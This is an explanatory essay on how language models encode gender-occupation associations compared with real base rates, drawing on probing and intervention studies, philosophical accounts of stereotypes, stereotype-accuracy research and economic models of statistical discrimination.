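# Accurate Base Rates and Stereotypes in Language Model Representations

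## Base rates, stereotypes and what a language model represents

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text, given the words before them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The text these models learn from describes a world in which some jobs, illnesses and income levels are more common in some social groups than in others, and the models learn many of these differences. Some of what they learn matches base rates, while some of it exaggerates a real difference or has no basis. A base rate is the share of a stated population that has a trait. A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait that is applied to members of the group. Scholars dispute whether a stereotype has to be false.

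Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that". The model assigned "she" a 22.4% probability of being the next word and "he" 3.1%. They measured bias by dividing the probability of the unexpected pronoun by that of the expected one, which gives 0.14. An unbiased model would score 1 on this measure.

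A model can also be judged against labour statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and the tables issued with it, 87.3% of the about 3.5 million registered nurses employed in the United States in 2025 were women. A model whose pronouns followed that share would score 12.7 divided by 87.3, or 0.15. GPT-2 is therefore almost exactly right by this standard, though badly biased by the other. The close match may be luck, since it rests on a single sentence in which the pronoun could refer to someone other than the nurse. Even so, no model can satisfy both standards for an occupation that is mostly female.

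Vig and colleagues also tried the prompt "The man said that", and GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. Few people would call that bias. "Man" goes with "he" by definition, whereas "nurse" goes with "she" only because of who does the job and how people write about it. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a large set of test prompts to contrast definitional associations, such as "woman" and "she", with associations like "nurse" and "she".

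### How predicting words teaches correlations

At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings so that the actual next word gets a slightly higher probability. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word.

Suppose that 88 of every 100 training sentences about a nurse continue with "she" and 12 with "he", and that nothing else in the sentences tells them apart. A model that splits its probability evenly between the pronouns incurs an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "she" 99% averages 0.56, with a large penalty for each "he". The average penalty reaches its minimum of 0.37 when "she" gets exactly 88%. Training therefore penalizes both ignoring the correlation and exaggerating it, without anyone having to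 build in an opinion about nurses.

However, a language model learns these frequencies from text, which is a poor measure of the actual population. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of feature films from several countries in which women made up 15.7% of the doctors. In American labour statistics, women hold 41.7% of the jobs in the largest category of physicians. A model that learned about doctors from film scripts would match the scripts but underestimate the share of women in the profession.

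Later training moves the association again. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 from its base version, which has only learned to predict text, through the three further stages that turn it into an assistant. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. By the last stage, the odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times those in the base version, enough to turn an even split into about 76% women. The share of female characters then exceeded women's real share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The shift is not explained by the data for the first added stage, where words marked as female outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male. But the ranking of jobs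 by how likely the worker was to be a woman stayed. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 7.4 times as high for a nurse and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

Many models show this pattern. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 models on 80 occupations. Almost all the models overused "she" for jobs held mostly by women, while "he" dominated in jobs held mostly by men.

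### Reading, changing and erasing a representation

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next, before making a prediction. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word, and this vector is the word's representation at that layer. Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector depends on context, so in "the nurse took off his coat and", the vector for "coat" can contain information about "his".

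To read a representation, researchers train a probe. They collect the model's vectors for sentences about people whose gender they already know, fit a small classifier to some of these vectors, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often take good performance to mean that the information can be extracted from the representation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the many such findings researchers made between 2016 and 2019, and urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Vig and colleagues had already pointed out that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it, and that the probe may have learned something that the model did not.

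A causal intervention addresses that worry by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in the text, the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. Researchers can also leave "nurse" in place, set a single component inside the model to the value it would have had for "man", and measure how much the ratio changes. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin that also affects the illness, because they have to separate the drug's direct effect from the aspirin's. They can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a model can be run on the same sentence with and without a change.

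*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines concept erasure as removing an attribute from a representation while leaving the rest as intact as possible. The standard method, from *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change to the vectors that stops any linear probe from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess would. A nonlinear probe may still be able to predict it.

### Three things called "the bias in the model"

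Arguments about bias in language models often run together three things that call for different measurements.

Attribute information is information in a model's internal state about which group a person in the text belongs to, such as that the person is a woman. A group association is a learned link between a group and a trait, so that mentioning one raises the probability the model assigns to the other, as when "nurse" raises the probability of "she". A reported statistic is the figure the model gives when asked directly how common a trait is in a group, such as the share of nurses who are women. One can find attribute information with a probe and a group association by comparing predictions.

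A model can represent attribute information that hardly affects its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B descriptions of people from 169 demographic cells, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under thirty, and compared its internal vectors with American survey data. At some places inside the model, groups that answer surveys differently also had vectors that were further apart. A probe on one such place came 21% to 31% closer to the true survey answers than the model's own answers did. But when Robbani swapped the whole identity in the prompt for another, the model's predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their error. Anyone who had looked only at the probe would have expected the model to treat these groups very differently. The experiment covered opinions, not jobs, and the model did use the information to some degree, since one of the interventions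 showed a causal route from identity to answer.

A system can encode group associations even if it can't represent an individual's gender or answer questions. Word embeddings, which researchers used before today's models, work this way because they give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) showed that these vectors encode base rates. Whether an occupation's vector leaned male or female, and how strongly, tracked the actual percentage of women in that occupation in the United States, decade by decade.

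Researchers can also mistake a group association in current models for information about an individual's attributes. If a probe returns "female" for "the nurse said that", it has detected the model's association between the word "nurse" and women, because the text doesn't specify this nurse's gender.

A model's reported statistic can also differ from its association. Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, and asked eight models the same question. The answers of the five general-purpose models correlated with the human ones at 0.81 on average. These reported statistics are coarse, since answers were given on a five-step scale from "almost always men" to "almost always women". They also measure perception, though for American occupations the perceptions matched official figures very closely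 (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers then asked the same models for film scenes, podcasts and other media about a person in each role, without mentioning gender. The characters were more male than the models' direct answers implied, by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

Other experiments find a gap in the opposite direction. The ten models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) typically made between 65% and more than 80% of the characters in their stories female. In 35 of 106 occupations, at least four-fifths of the characters were women, and even lawyers, a nearly balanced profession, were often mostly women. The two studies differ in prompts and language. Kazemi and colleagues found a clear male shift in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but outside the American setting it was small and statistically insignificant in English. The size of a group association in a model therefore depends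 on the prompt, and a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence of its size under another prompt.

### The nurse example in numbers

A hypothetical workforce, with proportions close to those of the American one, has 50,000 women and 50,000 men. Of these 100,000 workers, 2,000 are nurses.

| | Nurses | Other jobs | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,760 | 48,240 | 50,000 |
| Men | 240 | 49,760 | 50,000 |
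| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The probability that a nurse is a woman, P(woman given nurse), is 1,760 out of 2,000, or 88%. The probability that a woman is a nurse, P(nurse given woman), is 1,760 out of 50,000, or 3.52%. For men, P(nurse given man) is 240 out of 50,000, or 0.48%. In the real workforce in 2025, about 4.0% of employed women and 0.5% of employed men were registered nurses.

Both 88% and 3.52% describe the same 1,760 women who are nurses, first as a share of all nurses and then as a share of all women in the workforce. By Bayes' rule, multiplying 3.52% by women's share of the workforce (50%) and dividing by nurses' share (2%) gives 88%. A woman in this workforce is more than seven times as likely as a man to be a nurse, but more than 96% of women have other jobs. So "nurse" is strong evidence for "she", but "she" is very weak evidence for "nurse". People who hear that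 nurses are mostly women can easily confuse the two relationships, and a sentence such as "women are nurses" does not distinguish them at all.

Models make predictions in both directions. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested how well a model could name a person's occupation from a short biography when only the first name was changed. The model tended to miss that the person was a pastor when the name was strongly feminine, and to miss that the person was a dietitian when the name was masculine. Attribute information, the gender suggested by a name, triggered a group association even though the biography offered individuating evidence, or information about the particular person, which should have counted for far more than the name.

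### Four questions, in order

The table gives a definite standard for judging whether the association is accurate. A model that treats 99% of these nurses as women is wrong about nurses, whatever one thinks about fairness. The standard also needs a stated population, since respondents in the study by Kazemi and colleagues saw secretaries as mostly women in the United States and mostly men in India.

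Knowing that a generalization about a group is accurate does not settle whether anyone may apply it to a person. Someone who calls every nurse in the example "she" will be right 88% of the time, but all the mistakes fall on the 240 men, who get the wrong pronoun every time. Whether that is a reasonable guess, an injustice or both is a question for ethics and the economics of discrimination, and more data about nurses will not answer it.

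Robbani's result suggests that a successful probe is not enough to conclude that the model uses the association when it produces an answer. The model's own reports are not enough either, given the gap between direct answers and generated stories.

Ideally, removing a gender stereotype would stop a model from assuming that an unknown nurse is a woman, while the model would still connect "sister" with "she" and still answer 88% when asked about the workforce in the table. Veloso and Schütze switched off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped gender predictions in Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, and the models also became much worse at predictions that follow from the meaning of words.

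## What makes a belief about a group accurate

Philosophers disagree about whether a well-supported belief, such as the belief that most nurses in the United States are women, can be a stereotype. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, Blum (2004) reserves the word for false or misleading generalizations that people hold despite counterevidence. Suppose someone has learned that Midwesterners are unfriendly, but drops the belief after visiting the Midwest and finding the usual mix of friendly and unfriendly people. On Blum's account, this person held a false generalization but not a stereotype. Someone with a stereotype would have overlooked the friendly Midwesterners or treated them as exceptions. Blum grants that other scholars use the word without implying falsehood, but prefers the narrower use because it separates stereotypes from sound statistics about income, health or education, which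 help reveal injustice.

Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues that stereotypes should not be defined as false. "Women are empathetic" does not mean that all women are, so one unempathetic woman does not refute it, and it could well be true in a society that cultivates empathy mostly in women. The definition also has legal consequences. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. Justice Kennedy argued that mothers really do have a better chance of forming a close bond with the child, and that this was therefore "not a stereotype". Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that an impermissible stereotype may have empirical support. Beeghly sides with O'Connor, because if stereotypes are false by definition, anyone who can show that a generalization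 is true has a defence for discriminating on the basis of it.

Puddifoot (2025), in *Replies to Contributors*, also leaves truth out of the definition, describing stereotypes as social attitudes that associate members of some groups with a trait more strongly than members of others. A critic pointed out that this seems to cover the association between teaching in Durham and working in the north of England. Puddifoot replies that this is hardly a social attitude, and that the definition can exclude links that are true by definition or nearly so.

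The choice of definition changes what counts as a stereotype in a language model. Puddifoot's definition covers the link between "nurse" and "she" however closely it matches the workforce, provided that a model can have something like a social attitude, but it doesn't cover the link between "sister" and "she". Blum's definition requires comparing the nurse link with the real share of nurses who are women before calling it a stereotype, and also checking how the model handles contrary evidence, for instance whether it still writes "she" after the text has made clear that the nurse is a man. The possibility that a model may not have beliefs would not by itself rule out stereotypes, since Blum thinks that people can hold stereotypes without believing them. For example, a white pedestrian who grips a bag more tightly when a Black man walks past may never have endorsed any generalization about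 Black men.

The broader definition is more practical for studying models, because researchers can then identify an association first and ask how accurate it is afterwards.

### Ways of getting a group wrong

In the example workforce from the previous section, 88% of nurses are women, but only 3.52% of women are nurses. Someone who mistakes the first figure for the second overestimates the share of women who are nurses by a factor of 25. Reversing a conditional probability can also produce an underestimate. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, note that about 10% of Irish people have red hair, while the Irish make up a tiny fraction of the world's redheads. Someone who took the second figure for the first would underestimate how common red hair is among Irish people.

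A belief can also be accurate for a different population or date than the one in question. Bordalo and colleagues mention that Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the beginning of the twentieth century, and as high achievers at the beginning of the twenty-first. Judging the accuracy of a stereotype therefore requires specifying a date. A language model trained on books from both periods may have learned both associations, with no indication of which period a user's question is about.

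Language models are also especially prone to mistaking how often something appears in text for how often it occurs in the world. They observe only text, and writers do not mention everyone equally often. In the example workforce, 1,760 women and 240 men work in nursing, so 88% of nurses are women. If writers mention each man three times as often as each woman, perhaps because a man in the job seems more noteworthy, there will be 720 mentions of men for every 1,760 of women, and women will make up only 71% of the nurses in the text. If writers mention each man half as often, perhaps because novelists follow convention, women will make up 94%. A model that learned either body of text perfectly would be wrong about the workforce, even if it had more text of the same kind.

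Word choice can mislead too. Writers have a reason to specify "male nurse" but little reason to specify "female nurse", so counting these phrases could suggest that most nurses are men. The previous section mentioned the gap between the share of women among doctors in films and among real doctors, which shows how large such errors can be. People make a similar mistake when they judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind (what psychologists call availability), because repetition makes things easier to recall.

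### Exaggerating a real difference

Finally, a belief can get the direction of a difference right and its size wrong. Bordalo and colleagues developed a mathematical model of how this happens, based on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of representativeness. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group, even if it is rare in both. The theory is that representative traits come to mind first, and that people therefore give them too much weight. In one version of the model, the belief follows this rule:

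believed share ∝ true share × (share in the group ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and θ (theta) measures how strongly representativeness distorts the belief. When θ is 0, the belief is accurate.

Suppose that 10% of one group and 5% of another have an illness, and that θ is 1. For the first group, the illness gets a weight of 0.10 × (0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.200, and being healthy gets a weight of 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95), or 0.853. To make the shares add up to 100%, each weight is divided by their sum, 1.053. The believed share with the illness is therefore 19%, almost twice the true share. If θ were 2, it would be 33%.

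The same calculation lowers the second group's share from 5% to 2.4%. One group's rate is actually twice the other's, but a person with these beliefs thinks it is nearly eight times as high.

With θ at 1, the formula predicts that people will believe 98% of nurses are women, when 88% are, and that 22% of women are nurses, when 3.5% are. The second error is far larger because the formula depends on the ratio between the groups, and although few women are nurses, far fewer men are. Bordalo and colleagues use the formula to explain why people think of Floridians as elderly. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and more are between 19 and 44 than in any other age bracket, but Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of over-65s.

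The comparison group matters as much as the group itself. The Irish stand out for red hair when compared with other Europeans, but more for being Catholic when compared with the Scots. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people pictures of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts for 15 seconds. Thirteen girls wore purple and twelve wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours, while others saw boys in blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue of the boys. The share of participants who mistook a group's less frequent colour for its most common one rose from 35% when the colours matched to 46% when they differed. The girls' shirts were identical in both conditions, so the comparison must have caused the difference. The effect is modest, and it appeared in eight of eleven samples across all the experiments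 of this general kind.

Bordalo and colleagues also used two large surveys to study Americans' beliefs about liberals and conservatives, or about the two main parties. Respondents placed themselves on six- or seven-point scales for a range of issues and estimated where the typical member of each side or party stood. In 109 of 111 comparisons, the believed gap was larger than the real one, by 0.62 points on average. This is strong evidence that people exaggerate political differences. They acknowledge that the record is more mixed for race and gender, where some studies find exaggeration and others find underestimates or roughly accurate beliefs. The formula predicts exaggeration whenever two groups differ in how common a trait is, so the mixed record suggests that something else, such as everyday contact or published statistics, often corrects the error.

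The formula describes human memory, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to follow it. But if the people who wrote the model's training text exaggerated, a model that matches the text will also exaggerate.

### Statements without a number

People seldom express beliefs about groups as percentages. They say "ticks carry Lyme disease" or "nurses are women", without "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such sentences generics, and their truth depends only loosely on numbers. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian note that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. Most books are paperbacks, yet few people accept "books are paperbacks". Similarly, many more people would agree that Asians are good at math than that Asians are right-handed, although they know that far more Asians are right-handed.

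Beeghly summarizes several philosophical accounts of what makes a generic true. Sarah-Jane Leslie distinguishes generics about what most members of a kind are like, what is characteristic of the kind, and what is striking about it. Generics about striking properties concern dangerous or alarming traits, and can be true even if only a few members have them, as with the mosquitoes. On Ariel Cohen's statistical account, some generics are true if at least half of the group has the trait, and others are true if the trait is more common in the group than outside it. Other philosophers hold that a generic is true if normal members of the group have the trait in normal circumstances.

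Cohen's account gives odd results for the nurse example. "Nurses are women" is true on either reading. "Women are nurses" is false on the first reading, since 96% of women in the workforce are not nurses, but true on the second, since women are seven times as likely as men to be nurses. A speaker could therefore defend "Women are nurses" with correct statistics and still give the listener a very wrong idea of how many women are nurses.

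Experiments suggest that people who hear an unfamiliar generic mostly assume that more than 90% of the group has the trait, even though people accept generics on much weaker evidence, according to Bian and Cimpian. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, describe the same asymmetry for invented animals. People accept "Morseths have silver fur" when as few as 10% of morseths have it, but take the sentence to mean that nearly all of them do. Cella and colleagues add that little was known about whether the asymmetry also holds for social groups. If it does, one person could use a generic to describe a weak statistical difference, and another could take it to be true of nearly the whole group.

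A generic such as "women are emotional" doesn't state what share of the group it describes, so it cannot be accurate in the statistical sense until someone specifies that share. The estimate that a speaker has in mind, or that a listener forms, can be accurate or inaccurate. This matters for language models because their training text is full of generics. A sentence like "women are emotional" strengthens an association between two words but gives the model no rate to learn, so its effect depends on how often people write it, not on how many women it fits.

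### Measuring the accuracy of stereotypes

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's stereotypes are mostly accurate. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, complain that for most of the twentieth century researchers declared stereotypes inaccurate without checking. To check, researchers have to ask people what they believe about a group and compare their answers with a criterion. Common criteria are government records such as the census, meta-analyses of group differences, and self-report questionnaires from representative samples.

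The comparison usually takes one of two forms. A correlation measures whether people's estimates rise and fall with the true values, and a discrepancy measures how far the estimates are from them. A high correlation does not guarantee small discrepancies. If 10%, 20% and 30% of three groups finish college, someone who guesses 20%, 40% and 60% has a perfect correlation of 1, but every guess is double the true value. The correlation in the previous section between language models' answers and people's has the same limitation.

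For race, ethnicity and gender in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues report that the mean belief of a sample correlates with the criterion at 0.70 or more on average, and the beliefs of individuals at above 0.40. These correlations are large for social psychology, where fewer than 5% of effects exceed 0.50, according to a review that Jussim cites in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*. When beliefs differ from the criterion, they are no more likely to exaggerate real differences than to understate them.

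The correlation of 0.40 for individuals accounts for only 16% of the variation. Averaging the beliefs of a sample reduces errors that differ from person to person. Language models may get some of the same benefit because they learn from many people's writing, but errors that most writers share would remain.

The results are less uniform elsewhere. Beliefs about the personalities of different nations are almost completely inaccurate when compared with standard personality questionnaires, but one study that compared them with people's behaviour found high accuracy. Stereotypes about the values of ethnic groups in Finland had little accuracy, whereas Danes estimated quite well how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance. Political stereotypes in the United States get the direction of differences right but often exaggerate them by half a standard deviation or more,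 in line with the data of Bordalo and colleagues. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate", which fits the evidence better than a general verdict that stereotypes are accurate or inaccurate.

Whether a belief counts as accurate also depends on how much error is allowed. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, count an estimate as accurate if it is within 10% or a quarter of a standard deviation of the criterion. If 10% means ten percentage points, a belief that 13% of women in the example workforce are nurses would count as accurate, although it is nearly four times the true share. The margin is reasonable for common traits, but for rare ones, including most crimes, illnesses and individual occupations, it would count serious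 exaggerations as accurate.

Critics have also questioned the criteria. Blum observed that the statistics people cite in support of a stereotype rarely measure the trait in the stereotype. Hospital admissions for alcoholism do not show how many people are "drunkards", and intelligence test scores are not the same as intelligence. Government records can also be a poor criterion. Puddifoot discusses a critic's example of a society with a racist police force, where Black people are overrepresented among those arrested for drug crimes. A belief that matched the arrest records there could still be quite wrong about who commits the crimes.

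Jussim and colleagues agree that some stereotypes cannot be scored. "Girls should wear pink" is a norm, which no data could confirm, and other beliefs lack a usable criterion. In such cases, they argue, nobody is entitled to call the stereotype inaccurate either. This is a fair reply to people who assume stereotypes are inaccurate, but the same problem limits the finding of accuracy, because the averages cover only measured traits, such as graduation rates and answers to personality questionnaires. They provide little evidence about "lazy", "greedy" or "dangerous", the kinds of stereotype people worry about most.

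Bian and Cimpian raise a different objection, which is that studies asking for percentages have not measured stereotypes if stereotypes are generic beliefs. If stereotypes are instead statistical beliefs, they may have less influence on how people judge others. Bian and Cimpian cite an experiment in which participants said how strongly they expected an unfamiliar member of a category to have some trait. Whether participants accepted the generic statement about the category predicted these expectations better than their percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

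Jussim replied that Bian and Cimpian had no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that they had inferred inaccuracy from a mental process instead of measuring it. People can accept a generic statement without believing something extreme. Jussim, for example, agrees that "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau regularly reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. People's estimates also would not correlate with the census if they had no grasp of the statistics.

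The last point is correct, but Bian and Cimpian can accept it. They allow that people may know the numbers, and argue that people often rely on the generic anyway. To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to measure both a person's estimates about real social groups and the same person's judgments of individuals, and compare both with real outcomes. Jussim acknowledges in reply that only a handful of studies have tested whether relying on a stereotype makes judgments of individuals more accurate. Those studies typically found that it does, but he considers them too few for a general conclusion.

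People can be right about how common a trait is in a group and still explain it wrongly. Beeghly discusses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example "women are submissive", which might be true as a generalization in a society where men hold most of the power. Haslanger argues that saying it still conveys the false claim that women are submissive by nature. Beeghly replies that not everyone who uses a stereotype has such an explanation in mind, and many adults attribute differences between men and women largely to upbringing. She quotes Jussim's concession that the accuracy research "does not show that people correctly explain why group differences exist".

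## Judging individuals by accurate group statistics

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating individuals differently because their groups differ on average, without any dislike of a group. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a decision-maker who uses a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something relevant that is hard to observe, such as productivity. Gary Becker's older economic theory, published in 1957, explained discrimination by dislike. Becker's employer will give up some profit to avoid hiring members of a group, even with perfect information about every applicant, whereas an employer who discriminates only statistically would then have no reason to consider group membership.

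Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow founded the statistical theory of discrimination in 1972 and 1973. Economists often cite them together, but Fang and Moro point out that they explained inequality differently. Phelps assumed the groups differed and asked how a profit-seeking employer would respond. Arrow showed how employers' beliefs could create a difference between groups that started out the same.

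### Combining a test score with a group average

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out Phelps's model in a simple form. An employer wants to know a worker's quality, q, but sees only a test score, y. The score equals q plus a random error, u, which averages zero and is unrelated to quality. The test's reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from real differences in quality:

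r = Var(q) ÷ (Var(q) + Var(u))

To predict quality from scores, a statistician would fit a straight line whose slope is the covariance of q and y divided by the variance of y. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is simply Var(q), so the slope is r. In other words, when a worker scores a point above the group mean, a fraction r of that point reflects quality on average and the rest is luck. The best estimate therefore starts at the group mean and moves a fraction r of the way towards the score:

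estimate = r × y + (1 − r) × group mean

Suppose that quality has a mean of 100 in group A and 90 in group B, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. If the test's error also has a standard deviation of 15, r is 225 ÷ (225 + 225), or 0.5. One applicant from each group scores 110. The formula gives an estimate of 105 for the applicant from group A and 100 for the applicant from group B. The employer concludes that both were probably lucky, and that the one from group B was luckier. An applicant from group B would have to score 120 to get an estimate of 105.

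A better test, whose error has a standard deviation of 5, has a reliability of 225 ÷ (225 + 25), or 0.9. The same two scores then give estimates of 109 and 108.

| Reliability | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 108 | 1 |
| 1 (perfect test) | 110 | 110 | 0 |

With a perfect test, the score screens off group membership, meaning that the group adds nothing to the prediction once the employer knows the score. Most evidence about a person does this only partly, but combining several pieces of evidence does it more fully. For example, the average of nine independent tests of the worse kind is as reliable as one test of the better kind. Sometimes a single word is enough, as when a text refers to a particular nurse as "he" and the fact that 88% of nurses are women no longer helps predict that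 nurse's gender.

Someone can therefore start from an accurate group average and still make a statistical mistake by giving it too much weight once they have good evidence about the individual. The language model in the first section probably made this mistake when it failed to recognise a pastor from a biography because the first name was feminine.

Even when an employer applies the formula correctly, it systematically underrates some workers and overrates others. The estimates are right on average for members of a group with a given score, but not for those with a given true quality. With a reliability of 0.5, workers from group A whose true quality is 110 get an average estimate of 105, while equally good workers from group B get 100. Both estimates are too low, but the shortfall is 10 points in group B and 5 in group A because group B has a lower average. Weak workers are overrated in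 both groups. Those whose true quality is 80 get an average estimate of 90 in group A and 85 in group B.

Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps described economic discrimination between groups. They define such discrimination as average pay that is out of proportion to a group's average productivity, and in Phelps's model the two are proportional. Some individuals are paid more or less than their productivity warrants, but that happens within every group whenever tests are imperfect. Many people would still call this discrimination, since two applicants with the same score are treated differently because of their group.

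A test can also be less reliable for one group than for another with the same average quality. If both means are 100 and the reliability is 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, a score of 110 gives estimates of 109 and 105, and a score of 90 gives 91 and 95. If pay follows these estimates, both groups earn the same on average, because the second group's low scorers gain as much as its high scorers lose. But a model by Cornell and Welch, which Fang and Moro discuss, shows that if an employer has only a few jobs and gives them to the applicants with the highest estimates, the second group will get hardly any. The assumption of unequal reliability has some empirical support. Aigner and Cain cite a finding that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones.

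### Wrong beliefs that look like dislike

All of this assumes that employers know the true group means. Aigner and Cain thought employers would have to know them, because one who overpaid a group out of ignorance would lose business to better-informed competitors. They considered mistakes about group means an even less plausible explanation of lasting discrimination than dislike, since dislike at least gives the discriminator some satisfaction.

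In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) argue that mistaken beliefs about groups can persist, for example because employers may get little feedback on the people they turn down. The researchers reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Sixty-five discussed whether the cause was dislike or statistical reasoning, but only seven tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate.

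The omission matters because a false belief and a dislike can produce the same decisions. Suppose groups A and B both have a true mean of 100, the test has a reliability of 0.5, and employers hire anyone from group A whose estimated quality is at least 105, which takes a score of 110. One employer wrongly believes that group B's mean is 90, so requires its members to score 120. Another knows that the means are equal but dislikes group B, and hires its members only if their estimated quality is at least 110, which also takes a score of 120. A researcher who finds that the groups are equally productive, and assumes that employers know this, will attribute both employers' decisions to dislike.

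More evidence about each applicant would distinguish the mistaken employer from the hostile one. If both averaged nine tests, raising the reliability to 0.9, the mistaken employer would require only about one point more from group B than from group A, while the hostile employer would still require five to six points more. Bohren and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided the extra evidence is of the same kind. Adding a different kind, such as school records, could introduce new false beliefs about how informative those records are.

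They also measured beliefs directly in an experiment. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions, and another 577 to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles, which listed age, gender, nationality and details such as a favourite film. For each profile, the employer stated the most they would pay to hire that worker. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for every question that worker had answered correctly, minus the wage.

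Employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans on average, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly, a difference that could be chance. They offered men only 1.05 cents more than women, although the men had outscored the women by 3.32 questions. If employers knew the true averages, as is usually assumed, these offers would indicate prejudice against Americans and against men. But when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they believed, they said that Indians had outscored Americans by 2.72 questions, a false belief that was more than enough to explain the wage gap. The employers also thought that men had outscored women by only 1.89 questions, which explained most of the apparent prejudice against men.

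The employers then learned the true averages and made offers for ten more workers. The premium for Indians fell by half, whereas it should have changed little if the employers had adopted the false belief to justify a dislike of Americans. The gap between men and women widened from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, though the evidence for this change is weaker. Bohren and colleagues did not measure beliefs again, so some of the change could have come from practice or from a wish to please the researchers. Accurate information can also increase discrimination, because employers who underestimate a real difference will treat the groups less equally once they know its size.

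### Accurate statistics that employers help to create

Beliefs can also become accurate because people act on them. Arrow suggested how this might happen, and Coate and Loury (1993) developed the best-known model of it in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In the model, workers decide whether to acquire the skills for a demanding job, and employers then decide whom to promote to it. Employers cannot see who has acquired the skills, only each worker's group and an imperfect signal, such as a test or an interview.

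A simplified example shows how the model works. A promotion is worth $10,000 to any worker. Training costs vary among workers and are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both group A and group B. On the test, trained workers get a clear pass 20% of the time and an unclear result otherwise. Untrained workers get a clear fail 60% of the time and an unclear result otherwise. Employers promote anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

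Suppose employers believe that 60% of group A have trained. By Bayes' rule, 75% of the group's unclear results then come from trained workers, so employers promote people with unclear results as well as those with clear passes. Trained workers are certain to be promoted, while untrained workers have a 40% chance. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of promotion by 60 percentage points, which is worth $6,000, and the 60% of workers who can train for less than that will do so.

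Now suppose employers believe that only 20% of group B have trained. A third of this group's unclear results come from trained workers, so employers promote only those with clear passes. A trained worker has a 20% chance of promotion and an untrained one has none. That makes training worth $2,000, so 20% of the group will train. Employers promote 76% of group A and 4% of group B. Their beliefs about both groups are exactly right, although the groups started with the same costs and opportunities.

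Coate and Loury note that employers who attribute such a difference to inherent limitations would be mistaken, which is an extreme case of being right about a group but wrong about the explanation. Knowing the right explanation would not help any one employer much, though. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so a single employer who relaxed the standard for group B would promote more untrained workers without giving anyone a reason to train.

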